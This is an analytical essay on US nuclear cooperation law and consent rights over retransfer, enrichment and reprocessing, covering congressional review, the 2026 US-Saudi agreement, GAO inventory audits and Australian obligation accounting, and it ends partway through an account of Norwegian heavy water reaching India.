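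If the commission finds that an export fails the criteria, the President can authorise the export anyway and send the order to Congress, where it waits for 60 days of continuous session. As written, the law lets the two chambers stop the export with a concurrent resolution, which does not need the President's signature. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a similar legislative veto, and Kerr and Nikitin note that a concurrent resolution would now invite a legal challenge. The safe course is a joint resolution, but the President can veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to stop the export.

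### Exemptions and review by Congress

The President may exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions if he determines that requiring it would be "seriously prejudicial" to US non-proliferation aims or would endanger the country's defence. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it, while an agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. Congress passed a special law in 2006 for India, which could not meet the condition on full safeguards.

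The review lasts 90 days. The President first consults the two foreign affairs committees for at least 30 days, and then the whole Congress has 60 days. If a committee has not reported on the resolution after 45 of those 60 days, the resolution leaves the committee automatically, so a chairman cannot block it by keeping it there.

The review period is counted in days of "continuous session" of Congress. Weekends count, but days on which either chamber has formally adjourned for more than three days do not. If Congress adjourns for good at the end of its two-year term, the count restarts in the next Congress. A 90-day review under this rule can easily last four months, so anyone writing a waiting period should decide whether it runs in calendar days or working days.

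The President must also send Congress an assessment of the proliferation risk with each agreement. If the country has no Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 requires him to report to Congress on why the deal serves US security and then wait 90 days before submitting it. This delays the deal, but Congress does not have to approve his reasons.

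### Other suppliers' terms

Australia and Canada, two of the largest uranium exporters, also sell only to countries that have signed agreements with them. The table compares their usual terms with the American ones and the guidelines.

| What B wants to do | Nuclear Suppliers Group, Part 1 | United States | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send supplied reactor fuel to C | C gives the same assurances; A's consent only if B does not demand full-scope safeguards as an exporter | Consent | Consent | Consent |
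| Reprocess the spent fuel | Mutual agreement, where "appropriate and practicable" | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| Enrich supplied uranium | No general consent rule | Consent at any level | Consent at 20 percent or more | Consent at 20 percent or more |

All three countries ask for more than the guidelines do, as paragraph 4 expressly allows. They differ on enrichment, probably because they sell different things. Most customers for Australian and Canadian uranium run reactors that cannot use it until it is enriched. If each enrichment needed separate permission, the uranium would be almost impossible to sell. A 20 percent threshold allows ordinary fuel production without that permission but still covers the enrichment levels that matter most for weapons. American agreements can achieve a similar result by giving consent in advance.

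### The Emirates give up enrichment

The agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, which took effect in December 2009, closes the gap that consent rights leave. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), the United States may end cooperation if the UAE has enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory or engages in related activities there. This applies to uranium from any supplier. The UAE also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force. A State Department spokesman called the agreement "the gold standard" in 2010, and the name is still used.

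The UAE had already planned to buy its fuel abroad, so it gave up little at the time by making the promise. In return, an agreed minute attached to the text provides that the agreement's terms shall be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those the United States gives other countries in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for consultations on amending its own. It would have no automatic right to enrich, but the United States would find it awkward to refuse an ally that had accepted stricter terms than anyone else.

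### The Saudi agreement

That clause now matters because the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a cooperation agreement in July 2026. The talks took more than a decade and had stalled because Saudi Arabia refused to accept an Additional Protocol or give up enrichment. The agreement would run for 30 years and let Saudi Arabia buy American AP1000 reactors. Because it has no exemptions, it must contain the usual guarantees on retransfer and reprocessing.

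The US-Saudi agreement doesn't contain a Saudi promise not to enrich uranium. According to a September 2026 analysis by the Arms Control Association, a non-proliferation group that opposes the deal, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study. Enrichment would be limited to 5 percent at first, and the limit could rise to 20 percent after a further study. The enrichment could take place in an American-built plant in the kingdom, possibly a "black box" whose technology Saudi staff couldn't access. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

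Requiring written agreement is an ordinary consent right, and by itself it would concede little. A reported provision that the public has not seen is more worrying. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia would be free to enrich on its own or with another foreign partner after ten years if the study did not support enrichment. An enrichment plant built under that provision and running on Saudi uranium could fall entirely outside American consent. Two side letters on how the governments will carry out the agreement remain classified, and they may settle whether American consent would apply.

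Instead of an Additional Protocol, the two countries negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out. Saudi Arabia would have to report exports of covered material to the agency, and inspectors could visit covered sites at 24 hours' notice. But these measures apply only where the two countries are cooperating. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) objects that inspectors would have no assured access to undeclared sites, or to workshops that develop centrifuges without nuclear material present. This also weakens the consent right, because the United States can't object to a retransfer or a copied machine it doesn't know about.

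The agreement also fits badly with the suppliers' guidelines. Under paragraph 6, a country should receive enrichment technology only if it has an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", is implementing appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's Board of Governors has to approve the bilateral arrangement, but that gives Washington only a weak argument that the arrangement qualifies, because "pending" implies that a protocol is on its way and Saudi Arabia has refused one for years.

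Saudi export controls may be an even bigger problem. The same paragraph requires the recipient to adhere to the guidelines and to have reported that it has effective export controls. The US government's assessment, quoted in the Arms Control Association's September analysis, is that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Under paragraph 9, such weakness is a reason for restraint, because a government without working controls cannot reliably keep a promise about retransfers.

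Supporters of the deal reply that Russia or China would otherwise build the Saudi programme with fewer conditions. This argument has some merit, because a supplier has no consent right over goods it never sold. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) also lists greater influence over the kingdom's nuclear development among the benefits for Washington. But Russia and China belong to the suppliers' group too, and neither has given Saudi Arabia enrichment technology so far. Washington may also have a say over some foreign sales, because reactors from other countries can contain American technology. South Korea's state utility, one of the bidders for the first Saudi plant, sells a design derived from American technology.

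President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. Ninety calendar days would have ended on 22 November, but the review was still open in early December, presumably because recess days did not count. On 1 December, the sponsors of a resolution to block the agreement expected a Senate vote within days, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). The newspaper judged the resolution unlikely to pass both chambers. AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later in December.

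Democrats take control of both chambers in January and could still attach conditions to export licences by law, as Congress once did for China. Trump has added a condition that Saudi Arabia must first join the Abraham Accords and recognise Israel. The agreement doesn't mention this condition, so it doesn't oblige Saudi Arabia to comply.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that the Saudi terms could lead other countries to request similar treatment, and points to the UAE's right to seek a revision of its own agreement. Promising one customer the best terms in its region helps a supplier get a strict first agreement. But if the supplier later gives another country in the region better terms, it may have to offer the first customer the same.

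### The complaint against the suppliers' club

Most countries that buy nuclear goods had no part in writing these conditions, and only the group's members have a say in changing them. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, has objected to this at NPT review conferences for decades. It complains of "undue restrictions" on exports for peaceful purposes and wants controls that all countries negotiate and that apply to everyone equally.

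The objection has a basis in the NPT. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and materials. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted IAEA safeguards. The treaty contains no requirement to get a supplier's permission before retransferring or reprocessing what they have bought. To these countries, the suppliers seem to have added conditions after the bargain was made.

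The suppliers point to Article III of the same treaty, which forbids them to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. An uncontrolled retransfer could defeat that rule. Under their guidelines, they should also help buyers get access to peaceful nuclear technology. And no country has to accept a supplier's terms, since it can go to another supplier or do without.

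That last point is legally true but matters little when nearly all the suppliers apply the same guidelines. A better defence is that the retransfer rule depends on a country's conduct rather than its membership in the group. Any country, member or not, that demands full-scope safeguards from its own customers can retransfer ordinary items on assurances alone, without anyone voting to allow it.

The defence is weaker for enrichment and reprocessing. To qualify for that technology, a country must adhere to guidelines it had no vote on, and a supplier can still refuse under paragraph 10 if it is not satisfied about the risk. The group also exempted India from its full-scope safeguards requirement in 2008, although India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Countries that had joined the treaty and opened all their plants to inspectors could reasonably ask what they had gained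 by doing so. If the United States now supplies enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia without an Additional Protocol, a country that the group turns down for lacking one can cite that as another precedent.

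## Deciding a retransfer request

A country that has promised not to retransfer American nuclear material without consent needs US approval to send any of it abroad. US law calls this approval a *subsequent arrangement* because it comes after the section 123 agreement and puts part of it into effect. Section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act sets out how officials decide whether to approve a request. The section also covers other dealings between governments under an agreement, such as the storage of spent fuel, but not purely private contracts.

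Before 1978 there was little procedure. Foreign operators submitted a standard form, the MB-10, and officials granted requests "almost as a matter of course", according to a law journal article quoted in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (Greenberg, 2019). Congress wrote section 131 to make officials examine requests more closely.

### From request to approval

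Under the U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements*, the Secretary of Energy can approve a retransfer request only with the agreement of the Secretary of State, who also leads any policy negotiations over the retransfer. The Secretary of Energy must consult the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but neither can block a request.

The Energy Secretary must then find in writing that the approval "will not be inimical to the common defense and security". The Department of Energy publishes the finding and a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, and the approval cannot take effect until 15 days later. These requirements apply whatever the quantity of material. The department's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2010) concerned just 10 grams of plutonium and about half a kilogram of uranium.

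Section 131 sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision. Congress told the agencies to set deadlines for giving their views, to name the officials responsible for meeting them, and to tell applicants at the start what information they will need. It also promised "timely consideration" of requests to reprocess. But nothing in the section treats a delay as approval, so the material stays where it is until the Secretary decides.

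The Secretary must also report to Congress before letting a partner reprocess American material, send it to a third country for reprocessing, or retransfer more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium. The report goes to the two foreign affairs committees and explains the Secretary's reasons. The Secretary must then wait 15 days of continuous session, not counting long recesses.

In an emergency, the wait drops to 15 calendar days. The law lets the President declare the emergency, but a 1978 executive order delegated that power to the Secretary of Energy, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. The official who wants the approval can therefore shorten Congress's review of it.

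Congress can't do much in 15 days anyway. Section 131 gives it no special procedure for rejecting a retransfer, so members would have to pass an ordinary law and probably override a veto. In practice the wait works as advance notice. Congress kept a stronger hand over plans to store spent fuel from foreign power reactors in the United States, which it can examine for 60 days of continuous session and reject by resolution. (The resolution is a concurrent one, so it has the same constitutional problem as the one for export licences.)

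The reporting rule also leaves out highly enriched uranium, unless it is being sent for reprocessing. If a partner asked to send 100 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to a foreign research reactor, section 131 would not require a report to Congress.

A separate provision, section 133, does cover such uranium. Under the U.S. Code, the Energy Secretary must consult the Secretary of Defense about protection against theft and sabotage before approving any shipment of more than 2 kilograms of plutonium or more than 5 kilograms of uranium enriched above 20 percent. If the Defense Secretary sees a genuine terrorist threat, he must describe it in writing and list the improvements he considers necessary, but he cannot veto the shipment. Congress lowered the uranium threshold from 20 kilograms to 5 in 1994.

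The longest delay comes from the Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, an unclassified study of whether the safeguards and the partner's promises are adequate. The State Department must write one if any of the four agencies thinks the arrangement "might significantly contribute to proliferation". The department has 60 days from receiving the proposal to finish it, and the Energy Department can't publish its notice until the statement arrives or the time runs out. The Secretary of State can extend the limit by up to 60 days without asking the President.

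### Three kilograms of plutonium

Suppose B has reprocessed American fuel, with permission, in a plant that opened in 1990. B now wants to send 3 kilograms of the separated plutonium to C for a research reactor. Neither B nor C has nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Does the shipment cross it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount of US-obligated material | Yes | State Department agreement, consultation, public notice, 15-day wait |
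| 500 grams of separated plutonium | Yes, six times over | Report to Congress and 15 days of continuous session; a judgement on proliferation risk, because C has no nuclear weapons |
| 1 effective kilogram | Yes, three times over | B notifies the IAEA in advance |
| 2 kilograms of plutonium | Yes | Consultation with the Defense Secretary on physical protection |
| 8 kilograms, one significant quantity | No | Nothing in section 131 depends on it |

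Say B's complete request reaches Washington on 1 March, while Congress is in session. The law sets no minimum time for consultation, so in theory the agencies could agree that day, and the Energy Department could publish its notice and send its report to Congress the same day. The wait after publication ends on 16 March. Congress's 15 days start the day after it receives the report, so they run through 16 March, and the plutonium could leave on 17 March. B can give the IAEA its two weeks' notice in the meantime.

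If Congress is in recess from 6 to 21 March, the earliest date moves to 2 April. If one agency asks for a proliferation assessment and the State Department uses all 60 days, the notice cannot appear until 30 April, and the plutonium has to stay in B until mid-May.

B could avoid the report to Congress by sending six shipments of 500 grams each, because section 131 has no rule for adding shipments together. But each shipment would still need the Energy Secretary's approval, and officials would presumably notice the pattern.

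Requests take longer in practice. In a recent one, the operator of Australia's OPAL research reactor wanted to send 186 spent fuel assemblies to the La Hague reprocessing plant in France. An Energy Department official signed the approval on 30 April 2025, and the Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register on 8 May. The arrangement could not take effect before 23 May, and Congress's 15 days, which could run at the same time, also had to pass first.

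The assemblies contained 425 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and 4 kilograms of plutonium. That is more plutonium than in B's shipment, but it was still inside spent fuel, which made it much harder to steal or misuse. The 500-gram rule did not apply. Congress had to receive a report because the fuel was going for reprocessing, and there was enough plutonium that the Defense Secretary had to be involved as well.

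Under the department's terms, the French company Orano becomes the owner of the recovered material, and the plutonium is to go into fuel for civilian power plants in France or elsewhere in the European Union, unless the United States accepts another way of disposing of it. Seven years earlier, the Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2018) covered a very similar case, involving 4.4 kilograms of plutonium in spent fuel on the same route.

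### The timely warning test

For B's plutonium, the Secretaries of Energy and State must also judge that the retransfer will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation "beyond that which exists at the time that approval is requested". They must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have *timely warning*, meaning that it would learn of a diversion well before C could turn the material into a nuclear explosive.

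The test depends on the age of B's plant. The full test applies to reprocessing in plants that had neither handled power reactor fuel nor received American approval to do so before 10 March 1978. It also applies when more than 500 grams of plutonium from such a plant goes to a country without nuclear weapons. For plutonium from older plants, the Energy Secretary need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions. Congress probably wanted to avoid disrupting contracts with plants that were already running.

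The test compares how long C would need to make a weapon with how long the United States would need to find out. Suppose C could turn the plutonium into bomb parts in 21 days. The United States would have 16 days to respond if it learned of the diversion after 5 days, but only one if it learned after 20. The Senate committee that worked on the 1978 law wanted enough warning to allow "an adequate diplomatic response".

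IAEA safeguards have a less demanding goal. Greenberg points out that the agency aims to detect a diversion within the time a country would need to convert the material. Detection on day 20 would meet that goal but leave the diplomats almost no time. The IAEA estimates that converting pure plutonium oxide takes one to three weeks, so a shipment of separated plutonium can hardly pass the test on inspection alone.

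The executive branch therefore wanted to consider other evidence. When it assessed Japan in 1987, it conceded that Japan had enough nuclear material for a bomb and had, or could get, much of the technology. But it argued that Japan would have to reassign key scientists and obtain special equipment from abroad, and that American officials would notice. It also took politics and trade into account.

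Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), accepted only part of this. GAO's *B-230201* (1988) concluded that political and economic facts count only if they would help the United States discover a diversion sooner or respond in time, and that they could not replace a technical estimate of how fast the country could build a weapon. Leonard Weiss, an aide to one of the 1978 law's main sponsors, went further and called the test "essentially" technical.

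Greenberg argues from the statute's text that timely warning is a separate test. The Secretaries already consider politics when they judge the overall risk of proliferation, so Congress would have had no reason to single out timely warning if it meant the same thing. That is a good argument against letting general trust in an ally settle the matter. But a purely technical test has the awkward result that the most industrially advanced partners score worst, however unlikely they are to want a bomb. GAO's reading seems the most workable because timely warning comes first in the overall judgement but is not the only factor, so officials can still weigh a country's intentions.

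### Japan's move to advance consent

Japan's 1978 request to send spent fuel to Britain was the first test of section 131. Carter administration officials told Congress they would examine every such request separately. President Reagan changed the policy in July 1981, when he announced that the United States would not "inhibit or set back" civilian reprocessing in advanced nuclear countries where it posed no proliferation risk. A year later the State Department began offering approvals that would last for the life of a programme.

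Sweden and Norway received the first of these consents in 1984, and Finland followed in 1985. These narrow consents let them send spent fuel to La Hague or to Britain's Sellafield plant for 30 years without asking again, but they still needed American approval to bring the separated plutonium home.

The agreement with Japan, signed in November 1987, went much further. Japan could send spent fuel to the same two plants and bring the plutonium back. It could also reprocess American-obligated fuel and store plutonium at home, including in plants it had not yet built, once it had notified Washington. For international shipments under the consent, Japan only had to notify the United States beforehand, "or as soon thereafter as possible", which turned the prior consent rule into something close to a reporting rule.

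The United States kept the power to suspend the consent, but only under conditions agreed with Japan. It could use the power only in "the most extreme circumstances of exceptional concern", by a decision at the highest level of government, and for no longer and to no greater extent than necessary. It also had to consider the economic effects and deal with the problem in a way acceptable to both sides. An American president would find it hard to meet these conditions without a public quarrel with Japan.

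Majorities of both foreign affairs committees asked the President to renegotiate the agreement or submit it as an exempted one, which would have required a vote of approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Department also opposed the agreement. In March 1988 the Senate voted 53 to 30 against a resolution to block it, and the agreement took effect in July. In October another subsequent arrangement gave 30-year consent for shipping the plutonium from Europe to Japan by sea.

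The first 30 years ended in July 2018, but according to Kerr and Nikitin the agreement stays in force until one side terminates it. The consents were to last as long as the agreement, so they have presumably continued. Japan still needs separate approval for transfers the consents don't cover. In July 2020 the Department of Energy (2020) gave notice of one such retransfer, of 147 grams of highly enriched uranium.

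### Judging 30 years of shipments at once

No court has settled whether a government can lawfully make the risk judgement decades ahead. The executive branch maintained that consent given early is still consent. In its analysis of the Japanese agreement, it added that the permission covered only activities that "meet and continue to meet" American criteria.

GAO found no rule requiring officials to examine each shipment separately or to give their approval in a particular document. But it concluded that an agreement containing advance consent must also pass the tests in section 131, and that Japan's did not. Japan's technical abilities, its relations with the United States and the quality of safeguards could all change over 30 years, so nobody could be confident in 1988 that there would be timely warning in 2018.

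GAO accepted the Scandinavian consents because the spent fuel was going to countries that already had nuclear weapons, and American officials would review the matter again before any plutonium went to a country without them. This distinction is sensible because it is fairly easy to predict what France might do with a little more plutonium, and the prediction is unlikely to change much in 30 years.

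Greenberg thinks even those consents went beyond what Congress intended. The Secretaries have to compare the risk of a retransfer with the risk that exists when the partner asks for consent, which is an odd comparison for a shipment that will leave 20 years later. He also argues that a promise to seek consent means little if the same agreement grants it for the whole term. The wording supports his reading, but Congress saw these agreements and let them take effect.

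When members of Congress and public interest groups challenged the Swedish and Norwegian agreements in *Cranston v. Reagan* (1985), a federal court dismissed the case as a political question without ruling on the agreements' legality. In 2019 Greenberg expected judges to defer to the executive's reading of the law. The Supreme Court ended that general deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), but a challenger would still have to overcome the political question doctrine and decades of acceptance by Congress.

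### India, Euratom and South Korea

The 2008 agreement with India gives advance consent to reprocessing American-obligated fuel, but only in a new national plant that India must first build and place under IAEA safeguards. This keeps the fuel out of India's older plants. The two governments signed the detailed procedures on 30 July 2010, and Congress let them take effect. The procedures cover two new plants and provide for American officials to inspect the physical protection there. Using a third plant would require a new arrangement, which must go to Congress, whereas Japan could add plants by notification. India's condition is also easy to check, because it depends on whether a safeguarded plant exists.

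The European Union's members have the broadest consent. Their agreement with the United States, made through Euratom, took effect in 1996 and permits reprocessing at any plant Euratom designates. Greenberg thinks the United States gave up even the appearance of a consent right. The U.S. government never treated the agreement as needing an exemption from the nine conditions, so it must consider a permission written into the agreement to be prior approval. The United States had granted annual waivers for sixteen years while it waited for better terms, but it got little practical control over European reprocessing.

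The original 30-year term ended on 12 April 2026. The agreement renews automatically for five years at a time, and Kerr and Nikitin still listed it as active in September.

Britain left Euratom's arrangements and has had its own agreement with the United States since the end of 2020. Under that agreement, the United States consents in advance to retransfers to countries on a list. The Department of Energy (2019) proposed a list that included Australia, Canada, Japan and Euratom through a subsequent arrangement. Such a list is probably easier to revise than the agreement itself.

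South Korea wants what these partners have. Its current agreement, which took effect in November 2015, runs to November 2035 and then renews automatically every five years. South Korea needs American consent to enrich or reprocess obligated material, and the consent it has is not as broad as Japan's. The dispute predates the agreement. Varnum's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation* described in 2012 how Washington wanted to keep the 1974 terms, while Seoul sought to follow the precedents of Euratom, Japan and India.

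In October 2025, President Lee Jae Myung and President Trump agreed at a summit to widen South Korea's rights to enrich and reprocess. As part of the same package, South Korea pledged to invest $350 billion in the United States. Formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements began on 2 June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). By July, the nuclear part was moving much more slowly than expected, according to a column for the South Korean news service Newspim (유, 2026, *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건*). The governments were still discussing a revision in mid-September (The Korea Times, 2026, *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements*).

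The Saudi agreement has given Seoul a new argument. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) calls it inconsistent to let Saudi Arabia pursue enrichment while restricting South Korea. Kim (2026), in *South Korea Has Outgrown Washington's Nuclear Rules*, accepts that the old limits addressed real proliferation risks but argues that South Korea, the fuel market and American policy have all changed. Washington will find the comparison with Saudi Arabia hard to answer on safeguards grounds, since South Korea has an Additional Protocol in force and Saudi Arabia has refused one.

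### Weighing the two methods

Case-by-case review lets officials use what they know at the time of each request. If C's government has fallen since the last shipment, or its relations with the inspectors have worsened, the United States can leave the next request unanswered. To suspend the advance consent in Japan's terms, it would have to declare that a close ally had become an extreme case. The same doubts might be enough to delay an approval but not to justify a suspension, so advance consent changes the outcome even where the supplier can withdraw it.

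This leverage depends on the partner believing that the supplier might refuse. The officials who handled MB-10 forms could legally refuse requests but hardly ever did. A review that always ends in approval still gives the supplier a current record of quantities, destinations and uses, but a notification rule would provide much the same record with less delay.

Uncertainty is expensive for the partner, because a utility that signs a reprocessing contract or builds a plant needs to know that it can send fuel there for decades. GAO accepted that Japan had a reasonable need for predictable terms. A partner that can't get them may buy its next reactor and fuel elsewhere, where American consent rights wouldn't apply.

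GAO suggested a compromise that section 131 already allows. The agreement would set the conditions for approval in advance, and officials would still decide each request, but under a faster procedure. The partner would know which conditions it had to meet, and the supplier could still stop a shipment if circumstances changed. This would work only if officials decided quickly. Since section 131 sets no final deadline, the agreement would need to set one and say what happens when officials miss it.

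The Scandinavian agreements divided requests more simply. They gave advance consent for spent fuel sent to two named plants and kept case-by-case review for the return of the plutonium. This let the utilities plan their shipments and let American officials concentrate on the few requests where a mistake would matter most. It is probably the best existing model for a partner without nuclear weapons.

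The length of the consent deserves as much care as its scope. A supplier could give consent for five years and let it lapse unless both governments renewed it, which would force officials to look at the risk again. Under the Euratom agreement, permission to reprocess instead continues by default, and in April 2026 it was extended for another five years without anyone in Washington having to approve it.

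## How consent rights fail or are used as leverage

A consent right works only if the recipient asks for consent. If it sends American nuclear fuel to a third country without asking, officials in Washington have no request to refuse. They will learn of the shipment only if somebody is tracking the fuel, which the United States hardly tried to do for decades.

### Looking for American uranium

In 1992 Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 90 days to locate all the highly enriched uranium the United States had exported and find out what its holders had done with it. The commission estimated that about 17,500 kilograms was still abroad and compared its figures with those of the holders.

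GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) audited that exercise almost two decades later. The two sets of figures matched in 22 cases and differed in six, and in eight the partner did not answer in time. The matching holdings came to 1,160 kilograms, less than 7 percent of the total, so the largest stocks must have been in the other 14 cases. Even at the minimum enrichment of 20 percent, the remaining 16,340 kilograms would have held about 130 significant quantities. The commission wrote in 1993 that it was still reconciling the figures, but GAO found no sign that anyone had finished doing so.

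GAO was concerned that without an inventory, the United States could not tell whether its partners were asking for consent when they should. This does not show that any uranium was missing. Energy Department officials told GAO they believed that more than 10,000 kilograms was in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan and was adequately protected.

For the 2011 audit, GAO staff read all 27 cooperation agreements then in force, checked the government's export database and visited four countries that held American material. They also asked several offices for a current list of that material by country and site, but none of them could supply one.

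The agreements only partly explain the gaps in what Washington knew about its partners' holdings. Section 123 doesn't require partners to report what they hold, but all except four of the agreements let Washington ask for an inventory. It asked only five partners for one every year. The annual report for Japan ran to 69 pages, while the one for Euratom, which then had 27 member countries, was a single page of totals. The United States treats Euratom as one partner, so fuel that moves from Germany to France stays within that partner's jurisdiction, and Washington gets no consent request that would show where the fuel went.

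The export database recorded what left the United States and some later retransfers, but not whether a reactor had burned the uranium or a plant had reprocessed it. The IAEA could not supply much of the missing information, because its inspectors do not record which supplier's conditions apply to the material they measure, and the agency keeps countries' inventories confidential.

The Energy Department, the State Department and the commission rejected most of GAO's recommendations. They called a worldwide inventory impractical and unwarranted, and pointed to IAEA safeguards. Their best objection was that the agreements bind both sides, so if Australia had to list American material at a few sites, the United States would have to list Australian material at hundreds. That is a good reason not to demand site-by-site reports on ordinary reactor fuel, but the objection is weak for separated plutonium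 and highly enriched uranium because far fewer sites hold them. The commission itself conceded that knowing the inventory of those materials was "very important."

The Energy Department finished counting the uranium in June 2013. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), more than 13,000 kilograms was still abroad, including 3,526 kilograms that had never been in a reactor. American security teams had not visited eleven of the sites in at least 20 years, and those eleven together held more than 3,500 kilograms. The agencies still had no inventory of American-obligated plutonium, although the government had estimated in 1995 that plants would separate some 250 tons of it from European and Japanese fuel over the next 10 to 20 years.

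### How Australia keeps its accounts

Australia has kept much closer track of its uranium. Its partners must send the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) regular reports and the papers for each transfer. *Australia's Uranium Export Policies*, from the foreign ministry (DFAT), explains that ASNO checks these against shipping documents and its own calculations of how much uranium the reactors have consumed and how much plutonium they have produced. ASNO publishes the totals every year. At the end of 2023 they were as follows.

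| Australian-obligated material abroad | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Depleted uranium | 150,546 |
| Natural uranium | 38,483 |
| Uranium in enrichment plants | 27,932 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 21,547 |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 232 |
| Separated plutonium | 11.1 as printed |
| Total as printed | 238,741 |

The figure of 11.1 tonnes for separated plutonium is probably a misprint, because the rows add up to the printed total only if it is 1.1 tonnes. The 10-tonne difference is small compared with the total but equals 1,250 significant quantities, so anyone who publishes such a table should check this row most carefully, even though it is the smallest.

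Australia has an easier job than the United States because it mainly exports one product, uranium concentrate, and holds so little foreign material that reporting back takes almost no work. At the end of 2023 it had about 1.2 kilograms of foreign-obligated plutonium. Even so, ASNO describes its partners' reports as labour-intensive to process, and in 2023 it began working with those partners on a common machine-readable format.

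Australia has also been willing to lose sales over how its uranium is accounted for. It signed a cooperation agreement with India in 2014, but disagreements over reporting held up exports until the two governments settled them more than ten years later, according to The Tribune's *Why did Australia wait over a decade to supply uranium to India*. India bought uranium from Kazakhstan and Canada in the meantime.

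### Equivalence, proportionality and swaps

Even Australia can't track the particular atoms of uranium it exports. A Japanese utility might buy Australian uranium, have it converted in Canada and enriched in France, and later send the spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. Several of those plants mix uranium from many countries. DFAT's *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports* sets out two accounting rules that the whole industry uses to handle this mixing.

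Suppose an enrichment plant in B mixes 30 tonnes of Australian natural uranium with 70 tonnes from a supplier that attaches no conditions. It turns the mixture into 10 tonnes of uranium at 4.5 percent and 90 tonnes of depleted uranium. Under *proportionality*, 30 percent of each product is Australian-obligated, or 3 tonnes of the enriched uranium and 27 tonnes of the depleted. Under *equivalence*, any 3 tonnes of the enriched uranium can count as the Australian-obligated share, since nobody could pick out the original atoms. Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* quotes the government's comparison with a bank, whose customers expect their money back but not the same notes.

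The same share applies to the plutonium that forms in a reactor. If the 10 tonnes of spent fuel contains 100 kilograms of plutonium, 30 kilograms of it is subject to Australian conditions. If the enrichment had taken place in the United States, all 10 tonnes would also be American-obligated.

Owners can also move an obligation from one batch to another, which traders call an *obligation swap* or "flag swap". Say B has 3 tonnes of Australian-obligated fuel at one reactor, Northport, and 3 tonnes of similar fuel with no conditions at another, Southport. After a swap, B can send the Northport fuel to C without asking Australia, but it needs Australian consent to export the Southport fuel. The two batches must be of the same type and contain the same amount of uranium-235, here 135 kilograms. If the Southport fuel were enriched to 4 percent, B would have to put 3.375 tonnes of it under Australian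 conditions.

Most swaps are probably innocent bookkeeping. An operator with a little Australian uranium in each of several fuel elements may prefer to assign the whole obligation to one of them. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges*, Australia allows swaps within one country or within Euratom if they don't reduce the quantity or quality of the material under its conditions. Each swap between jurisdictions needs Australia's consent.

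In 1988 the German magazine Der Spiegel alleged that Euratom and the German firm Nukem had used swaps to avoid asking Australia before enriching Australian uranium above 20 percent. John Kerin, the Australian minister responsible, replied that the swap had met the terms of the agreement. The swap placed the uranium that went for high enrichment under American conditions and an equivalent amount elsewhere under Australian ones.

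His answer rebuts the charge that someone broke the rules, but it doesn't resolve the underlying complaint. Australia kept its rights over the same amount of uranium but lost its say over the batch it would have wanted to ask about. A drafter who cares about particular acts, such as high enrichment or export to a certain country, should forbid swaps involving material that is about to be used in those ways, or at least require notice of them.

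### Norwegian heavy water in Bombay

India needed heavy water in the early 1980s to start new reactors at Madras and Trombay, but its own heavy water plants kept breaking down. An Indian government audit, cited in the Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water*, put their output from 1978 to 1986 at about 190 tonnes, when the country's four uninspected reactors needed 600. Buying heavy water openly would have meant letting inspectors into the new reactors, and India wanted to keep their plutonium free of any peaceful-use pledge.

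In 1983 Rohstoff Einfuhr, a West German company owned by a broker named Alfred Hempel, ordered 15.18 tonnes of heavy water from the Norwegian manufacturer Norsk Hydro. Norway relied on two documents. In an end-user statement, the company promised to use the water for peaceful research and not to re-export it to any country outside the NPT. An import certificate from the West German government recorded the company's promise to bring the water into West Germany or, failing that, "not to divert them to another destination" without official West German permission. Norway's export licence named Frankfurt as the destination, but the certificate left the right to approve any later change with West Germany rather than Norway.

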